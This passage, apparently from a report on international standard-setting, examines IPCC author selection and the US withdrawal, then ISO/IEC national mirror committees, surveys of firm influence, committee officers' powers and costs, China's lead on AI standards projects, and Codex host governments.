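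These counts don't show whether an author brings local knowledge. Standring cites research finding that many Working Group III authors who counted as southern had made their careers in northern academic networks. The poorest countries have also gained much less than the global south as a whole. Low-income and lower-middle-income countries supplied 14% of the sixth assessment's authors, although nearly half of the world's people live in them.

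### What the bureau leaves uncorrected

The bureau balances its list after first judging candidates by their publications, a measure that favours rich countries. In 2003, English-speaking countries produced 66% of the science journals and 85% of the social science journals in the main citation index. A 2021 Reuters ranking of the top 1,000 climate scientists included five from Africa, four of them South African. A Kenyan drought expert who publishes in regional journals could know more about her subject than a well-cited European and still rank far below him.

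Access to computing has a similar effect. Climate projections need supercomputers, and a researcher said that even in Australia only one system could do the work. Scientists without access to a supercomputer have to assess models that others have built. This may help explain why Working Group I, which relies heavily on such models, has the lowest share of authors from the global south.

Chapter teams, rather than the bureau, recruit contributing authors, who supply passages, data or graphs. The teams tend to ask colleagues. In the first four assessments, 90% of contributing authors came from industrialised countries. Each working group's technical support unit has usually been based at the institution of the group's developed-country co-chair, whose government pays for it. Hughes concludes that the research networks around these institutions came to dominate the reports, though the IPCC has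 begun to give the other co-chair more support.

Some authors have more say than others once the team meets. A chapter usually has two coordinating lead authors, one from a developed country and one from a developing country or an economy in transition. Everyone Hughes interviewed on this point said that the one from the developed country led the work. When a discussion heats up and people talk faster, authors with weaker English struggle to follow and rarely interrupt. Fluent authors can be ignored too. An African woman told Gay-Antaki and Liverman, who surveyed women in the IPCC, that her English was very good and she was as qualified as the others, "but I was never listened to". When the sixth assessment moved online during the pandemic, poor internet connections cut some authors off completely.

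Some authors think the bureau already does too much to correct the imbalance. One coordinating lead author from the fourth assessment complained that half the lead authors in the chapter were not competent. Another author argued that universities and laboratories, not the IPCC, should fix the imbalance. They have a point, because a bureau cannot give anyone a good library or ten years of research funding, and at least one lead author from a developing country admitted to being out of their depth.

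There are two arguments against them. People learn the work by doing it, as the bureau's staff told the researchers Standring and Lidskog, and the IPCC needs governments to accept its reports. One contributor told the same researchers that half a dozen white European men could write a good report, but it would have a fraction of the impact.

The second assessment shows what can go wrong when authors have too narrow a range of perspectives. A chapter by Working Group III valued a human life at $1.5 million in rich countries and $150,000 in developing ones. Such calculations were defensible among economists, who derived the value of a life from income. Governments of developing countries were outraged and delayed the report's approval.

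### Government review and the summary

Experts review the first full draft, experts and governments review the second, and governments alone review the last. For the sixth assessment, reviewers sent more than 60,000 comments on the first draft and more than 120,000 on the second. The panel introduced review editors in 1999, partly because better oversight of how authors answered their reviewers might have prevented the dispute over the value of a life.

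Any expert can register as a reviewer without a nomination. Yet from the second assessment to the fifth, experts from developing countries made up only 13% of the reviewers, compared with 28% of the authors, whom the bureau selects. Five countries supplied 46% of the 1,162 reviewers of Working Group II's report for the fourth assessment. Finland, one of the five, had 51 reviewers and three authors on that report. Open registration mostly helps people who already have the time and their employer's approval.

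The review also prepares governments for the final negotiation, because officials who have commented on a draft know what is in it. Australia's national workshop, held since the first assessment, is the closest equivalent in climate assessment to a mirror committee. At the workshop, officials from several departments and outside experts agree on a view of the draft, which the Australian delegation takes to the approval session.

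At that session, governments go through the summary for policymakers line by line with the scientists who drafted it. They decide by consensus, so the text has to accommodate every strong objection, and governments have had passages reworded or removed. They accept the main report as a whole, without negotiating its sentences. Until the mid-1990s, environmental and business groups could also speak during approval. The panel restricted them after a 1995 session at which a US industry group and the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations appeared to be working together to delay the proceedings.

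Few governments make full use of their influence. According to Hughes, about half of the panel's 195 members regularly send representatives to its plenary meetings, and about a quarter participate actively. Hughes counted the interventions at a 2010 plenary in South Korea. Ten countries made 64% of them, led by the United States with 50, Switzerland with 43 and Saudi Arabia with 33. Saudi Arabia was the only one of the ten from outside the rich West, and seven of the ten had a member on the bureau. The pattern may differ when governments approve a summary, since this was a single meeting on the panel's general business.

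Attendance has not improved much since. *Summary of the 64th Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Templeton and Wilkins, 2026) reports that 106 members came to Bangkok in March 2026. A year earlier in Hangzhou, the talks overran, and many of the smallest delegations, mostly from island states and the least developed countries, left before the final decisions (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025*, 2025).

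### The United States without a government list

American scientists have written more of the IPCC's reports than scientists from any other country, and until 2025 the State Department nominated them. In February of that year, the Trump administration kept its delegation from attending the Hangzhou meeting, the first the United States had ever missed, and it nominated nobody for the seventh assessment. Researchers can therefore see what happens to a country's authors when its government stops taking part.

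Within weeks, ten universities, colleges and research institutes that already had observer status formed the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC. The American Geophysical Union (AGU), a scientific society that hosts the alliance, opened a website for applications on 20 March (*New US Academic Alliance for the IPCC opens critical nomination access*, 2025). AGU's *USAA-IPCC Calls for Experts* reports that the members submitted 284 names in April, but gives the number as 282 in a later statement.

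Harvey and Schonhardt (2026) report in *The IPCC said humans cause climate change* that 63 US scientists became authors. If all of them came from the alliance's list, about 22% of its nominees were selected, compared with 18% of nominees worldwide. Others may have nominated some of them, but the bureau did not penalize American scientists for their government's absence.

Estimates of the decline in US authors differ. Carbon Brief found 74 authors at US institutions among the 721 chosen in 2018 and 55 in the new assessment, a drop from about 10% to 8% of the total. Inside Climate News, in *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work*, cites IPCC records that show 46 Americans now and 210 in the fifth assessment. The two sources use different definitions, but together their figures suggest that most of the decline since the fifth assessment came before 2025, while the government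 was still nominating authors. Pamela McElwee, who chairs the alliance, told Inside Climate News that the lack of federal support could not fully explain the drop. She was not worried by it, because it made room for others.

The change in which institutions the Americans came from is clearer. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), a federal agency, supplied more authors over the first six assessments than any other institution. It had eight in the sixth and has one in the seventh, who is listed as holding the post until retirement on 30 April 2025. The University of California now has the most authors of any American institution, with five. McElwee told Harvey and Schonhardt that far fewer federal scientists had put their names forward because they felt unable to take on the role. Universities could submit nominations in place of the government's list, but they could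 not nominate scientists who were afraid to apply.

This has obvious flaws as an experiment. There is no second country to compare, the bureau was trying to raise the share of developing countries at the same time, and the alliance succeeded partly because it could raise money for travel. The alliance also depended on a rule that lets observers nominate authors, which the IPCC had adopted long before for other reasons. Without that rule, American authors would have needed a nomination from the bureau, an international body or a foreign government.

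The alliance is not a member of the panel, so it cannot stand in for a government in the later steps, the government review and the approval of the summary. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the American withdrawal, the US government will have no say in the wording as things stand. NASA also ended the contract for Working Group III's technical support unit and abolished its own post of chief scientist. The IPCC has kept Katherine Calvin, who held that post, as co-chair of the group.

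On 7 January 2026 the president made the withdrawal official in a memorandum, which the Federal Register published as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). This changed little legally. The IPCC responded that participation is voluntary and open to every member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization, regardless of any announcement, so a later administration could return by sending a delegation. The alliance said that month that more than 70 US citizens and US-based experts, including committee members as well as authors, would continue in their IPCC roles. In October 2026 it was still telling American scientists to watch its page for new calls.

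Scientists can write the reports without their government's help, but governments decide when the reports are published, and they have not yet agreed on a timetable. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among those that want the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions to appear after the UN's 2028 review of climate action, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the panel's October meeting in Addis Ababa. Others want all three reports before the review. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that on 4 December the governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable until March.

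### From climate authors to standards experts

ISO and IEC experts also need someone at home to nominate them. A national body that asks only people it knows will end up with a list like Britain's early one, and a country that doesn't search will usually have no expert. The problems of the chapter meeting probably carry over to working groups too, since their members mostly argue in English over drafts that change quickly, though nobody has published a count of who speaks in them.

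Standards bodies have no equivalent of the IPCC bureau to balance the experts nominated. When a national body appoints an expert to a working group, she becomes a member, and nobody compares her with other candidates or checks whether the group has enough women, newcomers or people from poor countries. The requirement that four or five countries promise experts before a project starts only sets a minimum number of countries. The share of developing countries among IPCC authors is therefore too optimistic a guide to their share in standards working groups. Contributing authors and reviewers, whom the bureau does not balance, may be a better guide. Developing countries accounted for 10% of contributing authors and 13% of reviewers. Neither group matches a working group exactly, because national bodies do not nominate them.

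Standards work also has no good substitute for an absent national body. If ANSI stopped appointing experts, American universities could not nominate their own directly. Liaison organisations can send experts, but they choose people to represent the organisation, so a university would have to persuade one of them to take its scientist.

The pressures on the experts also differ. An IPCC author gains professional standing, and publications largely decide who qualifies. A standards expert usually works for an organisation that the standard will affect, and qualifies by knowing the product and having an employer who will give her the time. Working groups may therefore favour large companies more than famous universities. The IPCC figures cannot settle this, because most IPCC authors come from universities and government laboratories.

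A country without experts has one advantage in ISO over the IPCC, because it can comment and vote on the entire standard, while governments in the IPCC negotiate only the summary sentence by sentence. A late objection can work, as it did over the value of a life, but those objectors had a bloc of governments behind them and a number that anyone could understand. It is much harder to rally people around a missing test condition in clause 7 of a draft standard. The national body would do better to look for the right expert before the drafting starts, with a public call and stated criteria, as the British focal point now does.

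## Agreeing a national position early

Good experts can shape a draft, but the mirror committee needs a single position for the country's comments and votes. Its members may compete with or buy from one another, so they rarely agree at the start.

### Settling a disagreement at home

ISO defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from "any important part of the concerned interests". It doesn't require unanimity. A chair applying this definition has to judge whether an objection is substantial and whether the objector belongs to an important part of the interests. The chair could overrule a lone patients' representative on either point.

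In the X-ray example, members had only six weeks to read the draft, find out what their employers or associations thought, write their comments and argue about them. A mirror committee that discussed the subject while the working group was still drafting can spend those weeks checking the text against a view it already holds.

If members still disagree, the committee can show everyone the objections and ask again. Under the rules of AAMI, an American association for medical technology, members of an advisory group may respond to the objections and then reaffirm or change their votes. The group sends a single US position to ANSI only after this step and any appeals.

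Most of the 41 national bodies that answered ISO's survey decide by consensus, but they differ in what they do when they cannot reach it. Some count votes if consensus is in doubt, and others pass the decision to a senior manager. Almost all send appeals to the parent of the group that made the decision, and one handles them like customer complaints.

If every attempt to agree a national position fails, ISO wants the country to abstain. ISO does not count abstentions, so a divided country has no effect on the result. This helps whichever side has more support among other countries. A company that likes a draft with wide foreign support therefore only has to keep up a serious objection to voting no, and it doesn't need to persuade its own committee to vote yes.

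The committee also has to decide how far its delegates may bargain. ISO advises it to tell them how flexible they can be on their own position and on other countries' comments. ANSI's *International Procedures* (2025) gives American advisory groups the same task for each item on a meeting's agenda. In the X-ray example, the committee might have told its delegates to ask for a new test after equipment changes, to settle for a duty to inform hospitals, and to oppose any text that contained neither. Without such instructions, a delegate either can't compromise or has to make the country's decision alone.

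### Why ISO rewards early agreement

In *Standards for global markets*, Büthe and Mattli (2010) offer a theory of why this work at home helps countries in international standard-setting. They had interviewed standards experts in the United States and Europe. Both groups expected standard-setting to keep moving from national bodies to ISO and the IEC, but the Europeans mostly welcomed the change, while the Americans were divided.

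One explanation for why some countries' firms have more influence over international standards is institutional complementarity, which means how well a country's own institutions fit the international one. Suppose that firms in two countries want a common standard and must work through the same international body. If the first country's institutions supply what that body rewards and the second's do not, the first country's firms will get their way more often, even if they are no larger or better at engineering. The fit can be an accident, because countries often built these institutions long before ISO mattered much to trade.

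ISO and IEC committees settle a project's scope and principles in the first stages and its details in the later ones. They do not return to an earlier stage unless the draft fails, so a firm that first hears of the project at the enquiry stage can dispute the wording but not the scope or principles.

The procedure also favors a country that presents a single position. Committees seek consensus among countries, so they try hard to accommodate any technical objection from a national body. If two American firms ask for opposite changes, the committee can't satisfy the United States by accepting either, and it can easily justify rejecting both.

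Mattli and Büthe (2003), in *Setting International Standards*, compare international standard-setting to a coordination game. In its simplest form, each of two countries most prefers a common standard based on its own practice, then one based on the other's practice, and least prefers having no common standard. If the first country gets its practice into the opening draft, the second must choose between its middle outcome and its worst, so it gives way and pays to adapt. A country that learns of projects early moves first more often.

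Countries also need engineers and travel money, but rich countries generally have both. Büthe and Mattli therefore used information and coordination to explain why some rich countries do better than others.

### Germany and the United States

Büthe and Witte (2004), in *Product Standards in Transatlantic Trade and Investment*, say the German system fits ISO well. DIN is a private association, but a 1975 treaty obliges it to consider the public interest, and the government paid 13% of its standards budget in 2002. When DIN issues a standard, it withdraws any competing standards. For each ISO or IEC technical committee, DIN has a mirror committee that elects the German delegation and binds it to the agreed position. DIN therefore settles both German standards and German positions on international ones, and a firm that wants to know what ISO is planning has one place to ask.

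In the United States, more than 600 private organisations wrote standards and often competed to sell them. There were about 93,000 American standards in 1996, over a third of them from the Department of Defense. One grade of copper-silicon rod had at least seven designations. The predecessor of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) tried to coordinate the other organisations, but they saw it as a rival because it wrote standards too. In the late 1960s it stopped writing standards and became ANSI.

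ANSI appoints a single advisory group for an ISO committee, but one of the competing US standards organisations usually runs it. Büthe and Mattli argue that these organisations treat news from ISO as a commercial asset and share it only with their members. A firm that belongs to a different organisation may hear nothing, and firms complain about the cost of belonging to all of them.

The American system has advantages at home. Firms can leave an organisation whose standards they dislike, so the organisation has a reason to keep quality high and to stop one company from taking over a committee. Büthe and Witte found no sign that either country's system produced technically better standards, and the theory is only that the American one suits ISO badly.

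Britain and France, like Germany, each have one main national standards body. Büthe and Mattli surveyed firms in Britain but not in France, so the French case is based on how the institutions are organised, not on what firms reported.

### What the firms reported

The whole project, which also covered accounting rules, included surveys of more than 2,000 firms and over 200 interviews, its directors report in The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy*. For ISO and the IEC, Büthe and Mattli surveyed standards managers and technical experts at firms in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The firms made chemicals, rubber and plastics, medical devices, petroleum products, or iron and steel. About 32% responded, giving 1,385 responses. Büthe and Mattli date the survey to 2001–02, while Büthe and Witte give 2002–03 and about 1,500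 firms.

Büthe and Mattli asked when firms usually hear of a new ISO or IEC project, how often the first proposal differs from the firms' existing practice, and what firms do to change the proposal. Most of the published results pool the four European countries.

| What firms reported | US firms | European firms |
|---|---|---|
| Standards will increasingly be developed internationally | 87% agree | 95% agree |
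| Standards should be developed internationally first and foremost | 52% agree | 93% agree |
| Usually hear of a project at the preliminary stage | Under 7% | Over 11% |
| Usually know of it by the public enquiry | Under 70% | 83% |
| How often first proposals differ from the firm's practice (1 = rarely, 5 = very often) | 2.42 | 2.06 |
| Early involvement is an important reason for success | 73% | 79% |
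| Often ask the national standards body for help | 3.1% | 16.0% |
| Often ask a government department for help | 0.2% | 1.6% |

Germany is the only European country with separate figures in the survey, so the survey can't rank Britain against Sweden. About 12% of German firms usually heard about a proposed standard at the first stage, and 85% knew by the enquiry. American firms were twice as likely as German firms to have practices that differed from the first proposal at least half the time. Mattli and Büthe judged that European systems differed much less from one another than from the American one.

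Few firms hear of a standards project early, and even in Europe only about one in nine usually knew of one at the preliminary stage. American and European firms differ more in how often they hear too late. More than 30% of American firms usually heard of a project only after the enquiry, when nobody can change the text, compared with 17% of European firms.

Büthe and Mattli then used a statistical model to estimate what makes a firm take part, controlling for exports, the cost of switching to the proposed standard, how often proposals differed from the firm's practice, earlier committee work, firm size and, for American firms, European subsidiaries. A European firm was 6.9 percentage points more likely than an otherwise identical American firm to take part often, and 11.5 points less likely to take part rarely or never. Firms with earlier information took part more, and firms that took part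 more reported more success.

The evidence is weakest for the last step, that taking part in meetings helps firms succeed. Firms that expect to succeed may be more willing to pay for the meetings, which would produce the same correlation. Büthe and Mattli infer from written comments in the survey that taking part came first.

### Power, merit and money

Some scholars of international relations expect powerful states to get the standards that suit them and weaker states to pay for the change. Büthe and Mattli reply that the United States and Europe were about equally powerful, so on this view their firms should have fared about equally well. The four European countries were each much smaller than the United States, which makes European firms' greater success even harder to explain by power. First proposals also did not simply copy the practice of the largest market.

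Büthe and Mattli also point out that firms seldom asked their governments for help. This is less convincing, because a government can act without being asked.

Europe might instead owe its success to its number of votes. American officials had long complained that Europeans voted as a bloc. Büthe and Witte call this baseless, citing ISO's review of its ballots. Of the 771 enquiry drafts in 2001, 400 passed without a negative vote, 168 passed with more than one, and 18 failed. If Europeans were regularly outvoting everyone else, there should have been more negative votes. But a country that expects to lose may give way in committee and never vote no, so the prospect of a European bloc may still have affected the text.

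The sociologists Loya and Boli see standard-setting as a scientific search for the best technical answer. If they are right, no country's firms should do systematically worse than another's. Their view could still hold if European practice were better, but Mattli and Büthe found few systematic differences in how firms rated the technical quality of American and European standards.

A firm's own resources are harder to rule out as an influence. Firm size had no effect in the model, but the model also controlled for whether an employee had sat on a standards committee before, which large firms can more easily afford. Size may therefore matter mainly because it gets a firm onto committees.

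Two findings favour Büthe and Mattli's explanation over those based on power or technical merit, which give no reason to expect either one. European firms heard of projects earlier, and they turned to their national standards body about five times as often.

More than a hundred countries use the accounting rules of the International Accounting Standards Board, a private body whose procedures, like those of the technical standards bodies, reward early information and a unified national position. In accounting, the Americans had the more coordinated institutions, and their interests tended to prevail. The United States had the same overall power in both fields, so that power can't explain why it did well in accounting and badly in technical standards. The size of American capital markets might explain some of its success in accounting.

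The survey in effect compares only two systems, so it can't separate the effect of fragmentation from that of other differences between the United States and Europe. Büthe and Witte themselves mention that American firms, with a huge home market, long took little interest in exports or in ISO. Their model accounts for exports but not for this lack of interest. *Beyond the transatlantic divide*, an article on standards for services, objects that such comparisons exaggerate the differences between the two systems and include assumptions about what makes a good one.

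### What has changed since the survey

The data are well over twenty years old, and the firms judged their own influence. Nobody compared their requests with successive drafts, as health researchers did for the Codex labels. A manager whose proposals failed for good technical reasons may have blamed the system.

ANSI's current rules address both weaknesses that Büthe and Mattli identified. ANSI announces proposals for new fields of ISO work in its bulletin, *Standards Action*, and asks for comments. An American organisation that wants to turn a draft national standard into an ISO standard has to say so early. ANSI expects the advisory group to raise its concerns then, while the text is still an American draft, so that the United States can support it later. Some American organisations can also submit their own standards to ISO under partnership agreements. The gap may be smaller now, but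 the rules alone don't prove that firms hear about proposals sooner.

The theory also covers less technology than it once did. It applies where one organisation is the accepted place to write a standard. The survey also left out software and electronics. In information technology, small groups of firms often form a consortium to write a standard. By one 1996 estimate, the United States had about 150 consortia and similar groups, and the rest of the world had 50 to 70. Firms join a consortium directly and usually pay to do so, so even a well-coordinated mirror committee has no standing there. American firms may therefore have less reason to fix their position in ISO.

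China's experience does not clearly confirm the theory. A government agency holds China's ISO membership and can coordinate positions across industries, and Chinese bodies now lead many more projects than they used to. But China had central coordination for decades before other countries worried about its influence, and in that time it gained money, engineers and a large export industry. Coordination may help only a country that already has these, which is consistent with the theory because Büthe and Mattli compared rich countries. China's rise also doesn't settle the argument with the power theorists, because its economy and its influence grew together.

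In Germany, DIN's mirror committees combine the views of firms and other groups, whereas under China's central control a ministry can start with its own view. ISO committees may overrule an objection that has no technical reason behind it, so a country gains little from unity if its delegates can't defend its position on technical grounds.

Newer work gives states a larger role than Büthe and Mattli did. *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* discusses "influence efforts" in ISO and the IEC and describes an urgent need to protect the system. *The International Electrotechnical Commission* (2023) treats China's rise more calmly, as one of the changes the IEC has absorbed without losing its central place. Neither work replaces the survey's figures on which firms hear first.

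### What one voice leaves out

To present a single position, a country has to keep its internal disagreements out of ISO. Once a national body has a position, ISO expects everyone involved to support it and not to express views in ISO that might limit its success.

When national committees each agree a single position early, a view can disappear even if many people hold it. Suppose twenty countries each have a mirror committee of ten, and three members of each committee, 60 people out of 200 in total, want developers to retest X-ray systems after equipment changes. If every committee adopts its majority's view, no country asks for the retest. If the same 60 people filled six of the committees, six countries would ask for it and the international committee would have to reply.

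Small companies and consumers are the most likely to lose out. Büthe and Witte report that large corporations dominated DIN's board and technical committees, even though the German system subsidised consumer representatives. Many of the European successes in the survey may therefore be successes of large European firms. The survey can't show whether they were good for anyone else, because Büthe and Mattli asked only firms. In the American system, a losing minority can go elsewhere, but only if it can pay, since the system doesn't subsidise consumer groups.

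A group outvoted in its national committee can sometimes still get its point heard internationally if it knows the right person. A sympathetic expert may raise the point in the working group, or a consumer group may be able to pass it to Consumers International if that organisation has a liaison with the international committee.

The test for capture, comparing what a mirror committee's members wrote with what their country submitted, can also show whether a minority view has vanished. It is also suspicious if a committee of competing firms, users and regulators never records a disagreement or abstains. Somebody has left out an objection if a consumer group raises it through a liaison organisation and the national minutes don't mention it.

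Members should also see the final submission, which ISO calls good practice, because a national body may occasionally make editorial changes for political or legal reasons after the committee has agreed. A lack of appeals is weak evidence that members accept a decision if the people who made it would also hear the appeals.

ISO wants mirror committees to keep records of their decisions, and a useful record includes who objected and why. American advisory groups have to keep their records until the standard is next revised, when anyone whose objection proved correct will need them.

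## Leading the drafting

A mirror committee can agree its position early and still find little of it in the text, because the international committee's officers set the timetable, write the draft and decide what happens to each comment. National bodies nominate most of these officers, so a country that wants more influence over a standard can offer to fill one of these roles.

### What the officers can do to a text

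Each ISO or IEC committee has a secretariat run by one national body, which appoints the committee manager, called the secretary in the IEC. The manager draws up the agenda, sends out the documents and writes the minutes. The secretariat also nominates the committee's chair for an initial term of up to six years. The technical management board, which oversees all the committees, must approve the chair of a full committee. Two-thirds of the parent committee's voting P-members must approve the chair of a subcommittee. ISO/IEC procedures encourage secretariats to consider candidates from other countries but don't require it.

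The secretariat helps to set a project's target dates, which can determine how technical questions are resolved. Without an extension, ISO or the IEC cancels a project that has not reached the enquiry stage within 30 months, six months before its 36-month limit. Late in that period, a comment that calls for new experiments may be rejected simply because there is no time to run them. The committee manager can have the time limit paused while laboratories compare results from a test method, but must request it.

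The committee appoints the project leader but must take the proposer's nomination into account. The proposer also supplies the first draft or outline, so it influences both the initial text and the choice of who manages it. This influence is a large part of the advantage of early involvement.

The working group's convenor calls and chairs its meetings. She can invite a guest to at most two meetings, and she can report inactive experts, which may lead to their removal. The committee appoints her for up to three years at a time and may reappoint her without limit.

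The project editor maintains the draft. Formally this is the weakest post, because the editor has to follow the group's instructions. But thirty people can't easily word a sentence together, so they usually agree on a point and leave the wording to the editor. In the X-ray example, the group might have agreed only that developers should tell hospitals about changes of equipment. An editor could turn that into "shall state which changes to the imaging equipment require a new test" or into "should provide information on relevant equipment changes". Either sentence would be consistent with the minutes, but only the first would give a hospital a requirement to insist on. An expert who prefers the first has to notice if the next draft uses the second.

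The officers also propose how to handle national comments. After a committee draft, the committee manager consults the chair and the project leader and proposes a meeting, a revised draft or a move straight to the enquiry. If the manager doesn't propose a meeting, the secretariat has to record what it did with each comment. It takes two P-members, objecting within eight weeks, to force a meeting, so a mirror committee unhappy with how its comment was handled needs to find an ally abroad in that time. The same rule applies to the chair's decision after the enquiry vote.

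Before the enquiry, the chair consults the committee manager and, if necessary, the project leader, and judges whether the P-members have reached consensus. Like the chair of a national committee, they also decide whose objections are important enough to count, and only record the others. They must try to resolve any objection they accept as serious, but can proceed if they fail. If the chair is in doubt about a revised draft, the support of two-thirds of the P-members voting may be enough.

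### The duty to be neutral

The chair, secretariat, convenor, project leader and project editor must act "in a purely international capacity" and give up any national position. The chair has no vote and can't serve as a delegate in the same committee. ISO tells new convenors in their toolkit to treat every expert's views equally and to give each expert one voice. A country that sends six experts to a working group therefore has six voices, unless the committee has limited the number of experts per country.

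Enforcement depends mostly on complaints. If a secretariat persistently fails in its duties, any national body can ask the technical management board to consider moving it to another country. The parent committee decides by majority vote whether to move a subcommittee's secretariat. The committee, not the convenor's own country, decides whether to replace a convenor, and its manager has to invite other candidates before each new term. National bodies can appeal against particular decisions, and ISO has a procedure for breaches of its code of ethics.

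These remedies work best against obvious failures, such as minutes that never appear. It is much harder to show that an editor deliberately chose the weaker of two defensible sentences. The duty is also worded in terms of countries, although a convenor who works for a manufacturer may feel more pressure from her employer than from her national body.

Even a strictly neutral secretariat helps its country. The committee manager often works for the same organisation that hosts the country's mirror committee, hears early which projects are coming and knows the experts personally. This breaks no rules, and in return the other countries have the administration done for them.

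### Which countries hold the posts

At the end of 2023, 37 of ISO's 169 members ran at least one committee secretariat (ISO, 2024). The IEC figures in the table are for 2024 and come from *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition*. Those for France, Japan and the United Kingdom are calculated from their percentage shares.

| Country | ISO secretariats | ISO convenorships | IEC secretariats |
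|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 133 | 367 | 38 |
| United States | 93 | 416 | 27 |
| France | 82 | 220 | 22 |
| China | 81 | 292 | 15 |
| Japan | 81 | 228 | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 75 | 229 | 19 |
| All others | 224 | 751 | 52 |

The six countries hold about 70% of the posts in each column. China's position has changed most. It held 21 ISO secretariats and convenorships in 1998 and 373 in 2023. In 2012 it held about a third of its present total. Its IEC secretariats rose from six in 2012 to 15 in 2024. Germany, the United States and the United Kingdom have all lost ISO posts since about 2015.

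Despite China's gains, members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, still held 84% of the ISO posts in 2023 and more than 90% of the IEC secretariats in 2024. Non-OECD countries other than China held 4.5% of the ISO posts, and their share has barely changed in ten years.

The same study compared ISO and IEC posts with each country's patents and scientific articles. Countries with more patents tend to hold more posts, and European countries hold more than their patents and articles would predict. The study attributes most of China's rise to its growing economy and research, and finds no sign so far that anyone has captured ISO or the IEC. It counts posts, not changes to texts, so it can't show what China's officers did with particular drafts.

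The counts also give a secretariat for screw threads the same weight as one for artificial intelligence. They classify officers by national body rather than employer, so a multinational company with offices in six countries could pay for experts in six delegations and none of the tables would show it.

### What it costs to take part

ISO and the IEC include travel and the value of experts' time, as well as their own budgets, in the cost of a standard. They don't publish a cost per expert, but it is easy to estimate roughly.

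Suppose a project takes three years and its working group meets twice a year, for three days each time. Two meetings a year is close to the average, since ISO's working groups and similar bodies held 7,154 meetings in 2023, or about 2.3 each. About nine in ten of those meetings allowed people to join online, so suppose the expert travels to three of the six. Suppose also that a day of her time costs her employer $800 and a trip costs $3,000.

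| Item | Days | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Six meetings of three days | 18 | $14,400 |
| Preparation, two days per meeting | 12 | $9,600 |
| Drafting and comments, one day a month | 36 | $28,800 |
| Mirror committee, half a day a month | 18 | $14,400 |
| Travelling time, two days per trip | 6 | $4,800 |
| Fares and hotels for three trips | – | $9,000 |
| Total | 90 | $81,000 |

All the figures in this estimate are assumptions except the frequency of meetings, and the total depends mostly on the daily rate. At $1,500 a day, the total would be $144,000. At the original rate, the expert's work would still cost about $67,000 if she never travelled, so online meetings save less than one might expect. In a country where her day costs $150, the total falls to $22,500, but fares and hotels make up 40% of it, compared with 11% at the original rate.

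Leading the drafting costs more. If an editor spent two days a month on the text instead of one, the total would be about $110,000. ISO reported that the work of all its committee secretariats in 2020 was equivalent to about 500 full-time staff. That averages roughly two-thirds of a full-time post for each of some 770 committees and subcommittees, or about $115,000 a year at the same daily rate. A national body must also give twelve months' notice before handing a secretariat back.

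### China's 78 AI projects

On 24 November 2026, China's market regulator, which oversees the national standards body, announced that China leads the development of 78 international AI standards. According to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), 29 of them are foundational, covering subjects such as data governance, human-computer interaction, security and trustworthiness. The other 49 are for particular sectors, including smart cities and manufacturing.

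The English report counts all 78 standards as led by China, but that number combines two roles. Fu (2026) writes in *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*, a Chinese report on the same press conference, that China led the 29 foundational standards, while the regulator "coordinated and promoted" work by 15 Chinese technical bodies on the other 49.

The projects are also at different stages. ISO and the IEC published the data quality standard ISO/IEC 5259-4 in 2024. The first part of a series on predictive maintenance, the use of AI to forecast when machines will fail, has also been published. A standard on using AI to run smart cities, with experts from 16 countries, only recently became a formal project. A guideline on the risks of generative AI, which China developed with several other countries, is still described as a proposal. In logistics, China initiated a new ISO committee and now runs its secretariat.

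An official at the China Electronics Standardization Institute said that EU bodies had adopted ISO/IEC 5259-4 as an important technical reference for judging whether AI complies with the rules. Fu doesn't name the bodies. If the claim is right, it is better evidence of influence than the total of 78, because organizations outside China chose to use the text.

### What leading a project proves

Leading an approved project shows that the proposer could find a competent leader and that enough countries wanted the standard, or at least didn't mind it, for the proposal to pass. It doesn't show how much of the proposer's draft remains in the final text, since other countries comment on the draft for two or three years and then vote.

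Governments can also raise the number of proposals without improving them. *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* notes that the Chinese state has offered companies tax credits or subsidies based on how many experts they send or how many proposals they submit. A company that receives money for each proposal has a reason to split one good idea into several.

China's official totals allow a crude check on whether its proposals become published standards. Li (2026), in *2025年我国标准国际化工作成效显著*, reports 1,740 Chinese proposals to ISO and the IEC between 2021 and 2025, including 505 in 2025. Over what appears to be the same five years, ISO and the IEC published 1,183 standards whose development China had led, 285 of them in 2025. That is 68 published standards for every 100 proposals.

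The true success rate could be higher than this ratio, because many of the standards published by 2025 began as proposals before 2021, when China was submitting fewer. It could also be lower, because the published total may include revisions of older standards, which need no new proposal. The ratio makes it unlikely that most Chinese proposals are made only for show, but it doesn't measure how far other countries rewrote them.

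To find that out, somebody would have to compare the first drafts with the published texts, as health researchers did for the Codex food labels. *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* recommends that ISO and the IEC publish more data on votes, proposals and contributions, partly so that researchers can see how states influence the work.

Japan's government has run into the same difficulty in setting its targets. In the Cabinet Secretariat's draft plan for 2026, *知的財産推進計画２０２６・国際標準部分抜粋（案）*, the government says it wants to stay among the top five holders of ISO and IEC secretariats in 2030 and plans to count the standards that Japan proposes and gets adopted. In a footnote, it warns officials not to judge by the number of proposals or standards alone, since the aim is to shape rules that favour Japan.

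A mirror committee facing a foreign-led project can ignore most of these totals. It needs to know which clauses came from the leader's first draft, which of those clauses other countries tried to change, and what the officers did with their comments. Its own experts can usually find this out.

### Host governments in Codex

Leadership in Codex is more openly national. The Codex Commission assigns most of its committees to host governments, which appoint the chairs, provide staff and pay for the sessions. Canada hosts the committee on food labelling, Germany the one on nutrition, the United States the one on food hygiene, and China the ones on additives and pesticide residues. The chair must be impartial and doesn't speak for the host country's delegation.

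The committees generally meet only every year or two, so countries do much of the drafting between meetings, in electronic working groups. One country leads each group, often with one or two others, and any member or observer may join. The leaders circulate questions and drafts, collect the replies, write the next version and recommend what the committee should do with it. They decide which replies to treat as the general view and which as exceptions. A delegation outside the group sees the draft only when it reaches the full committee, which may have an hour or two to discuss it.

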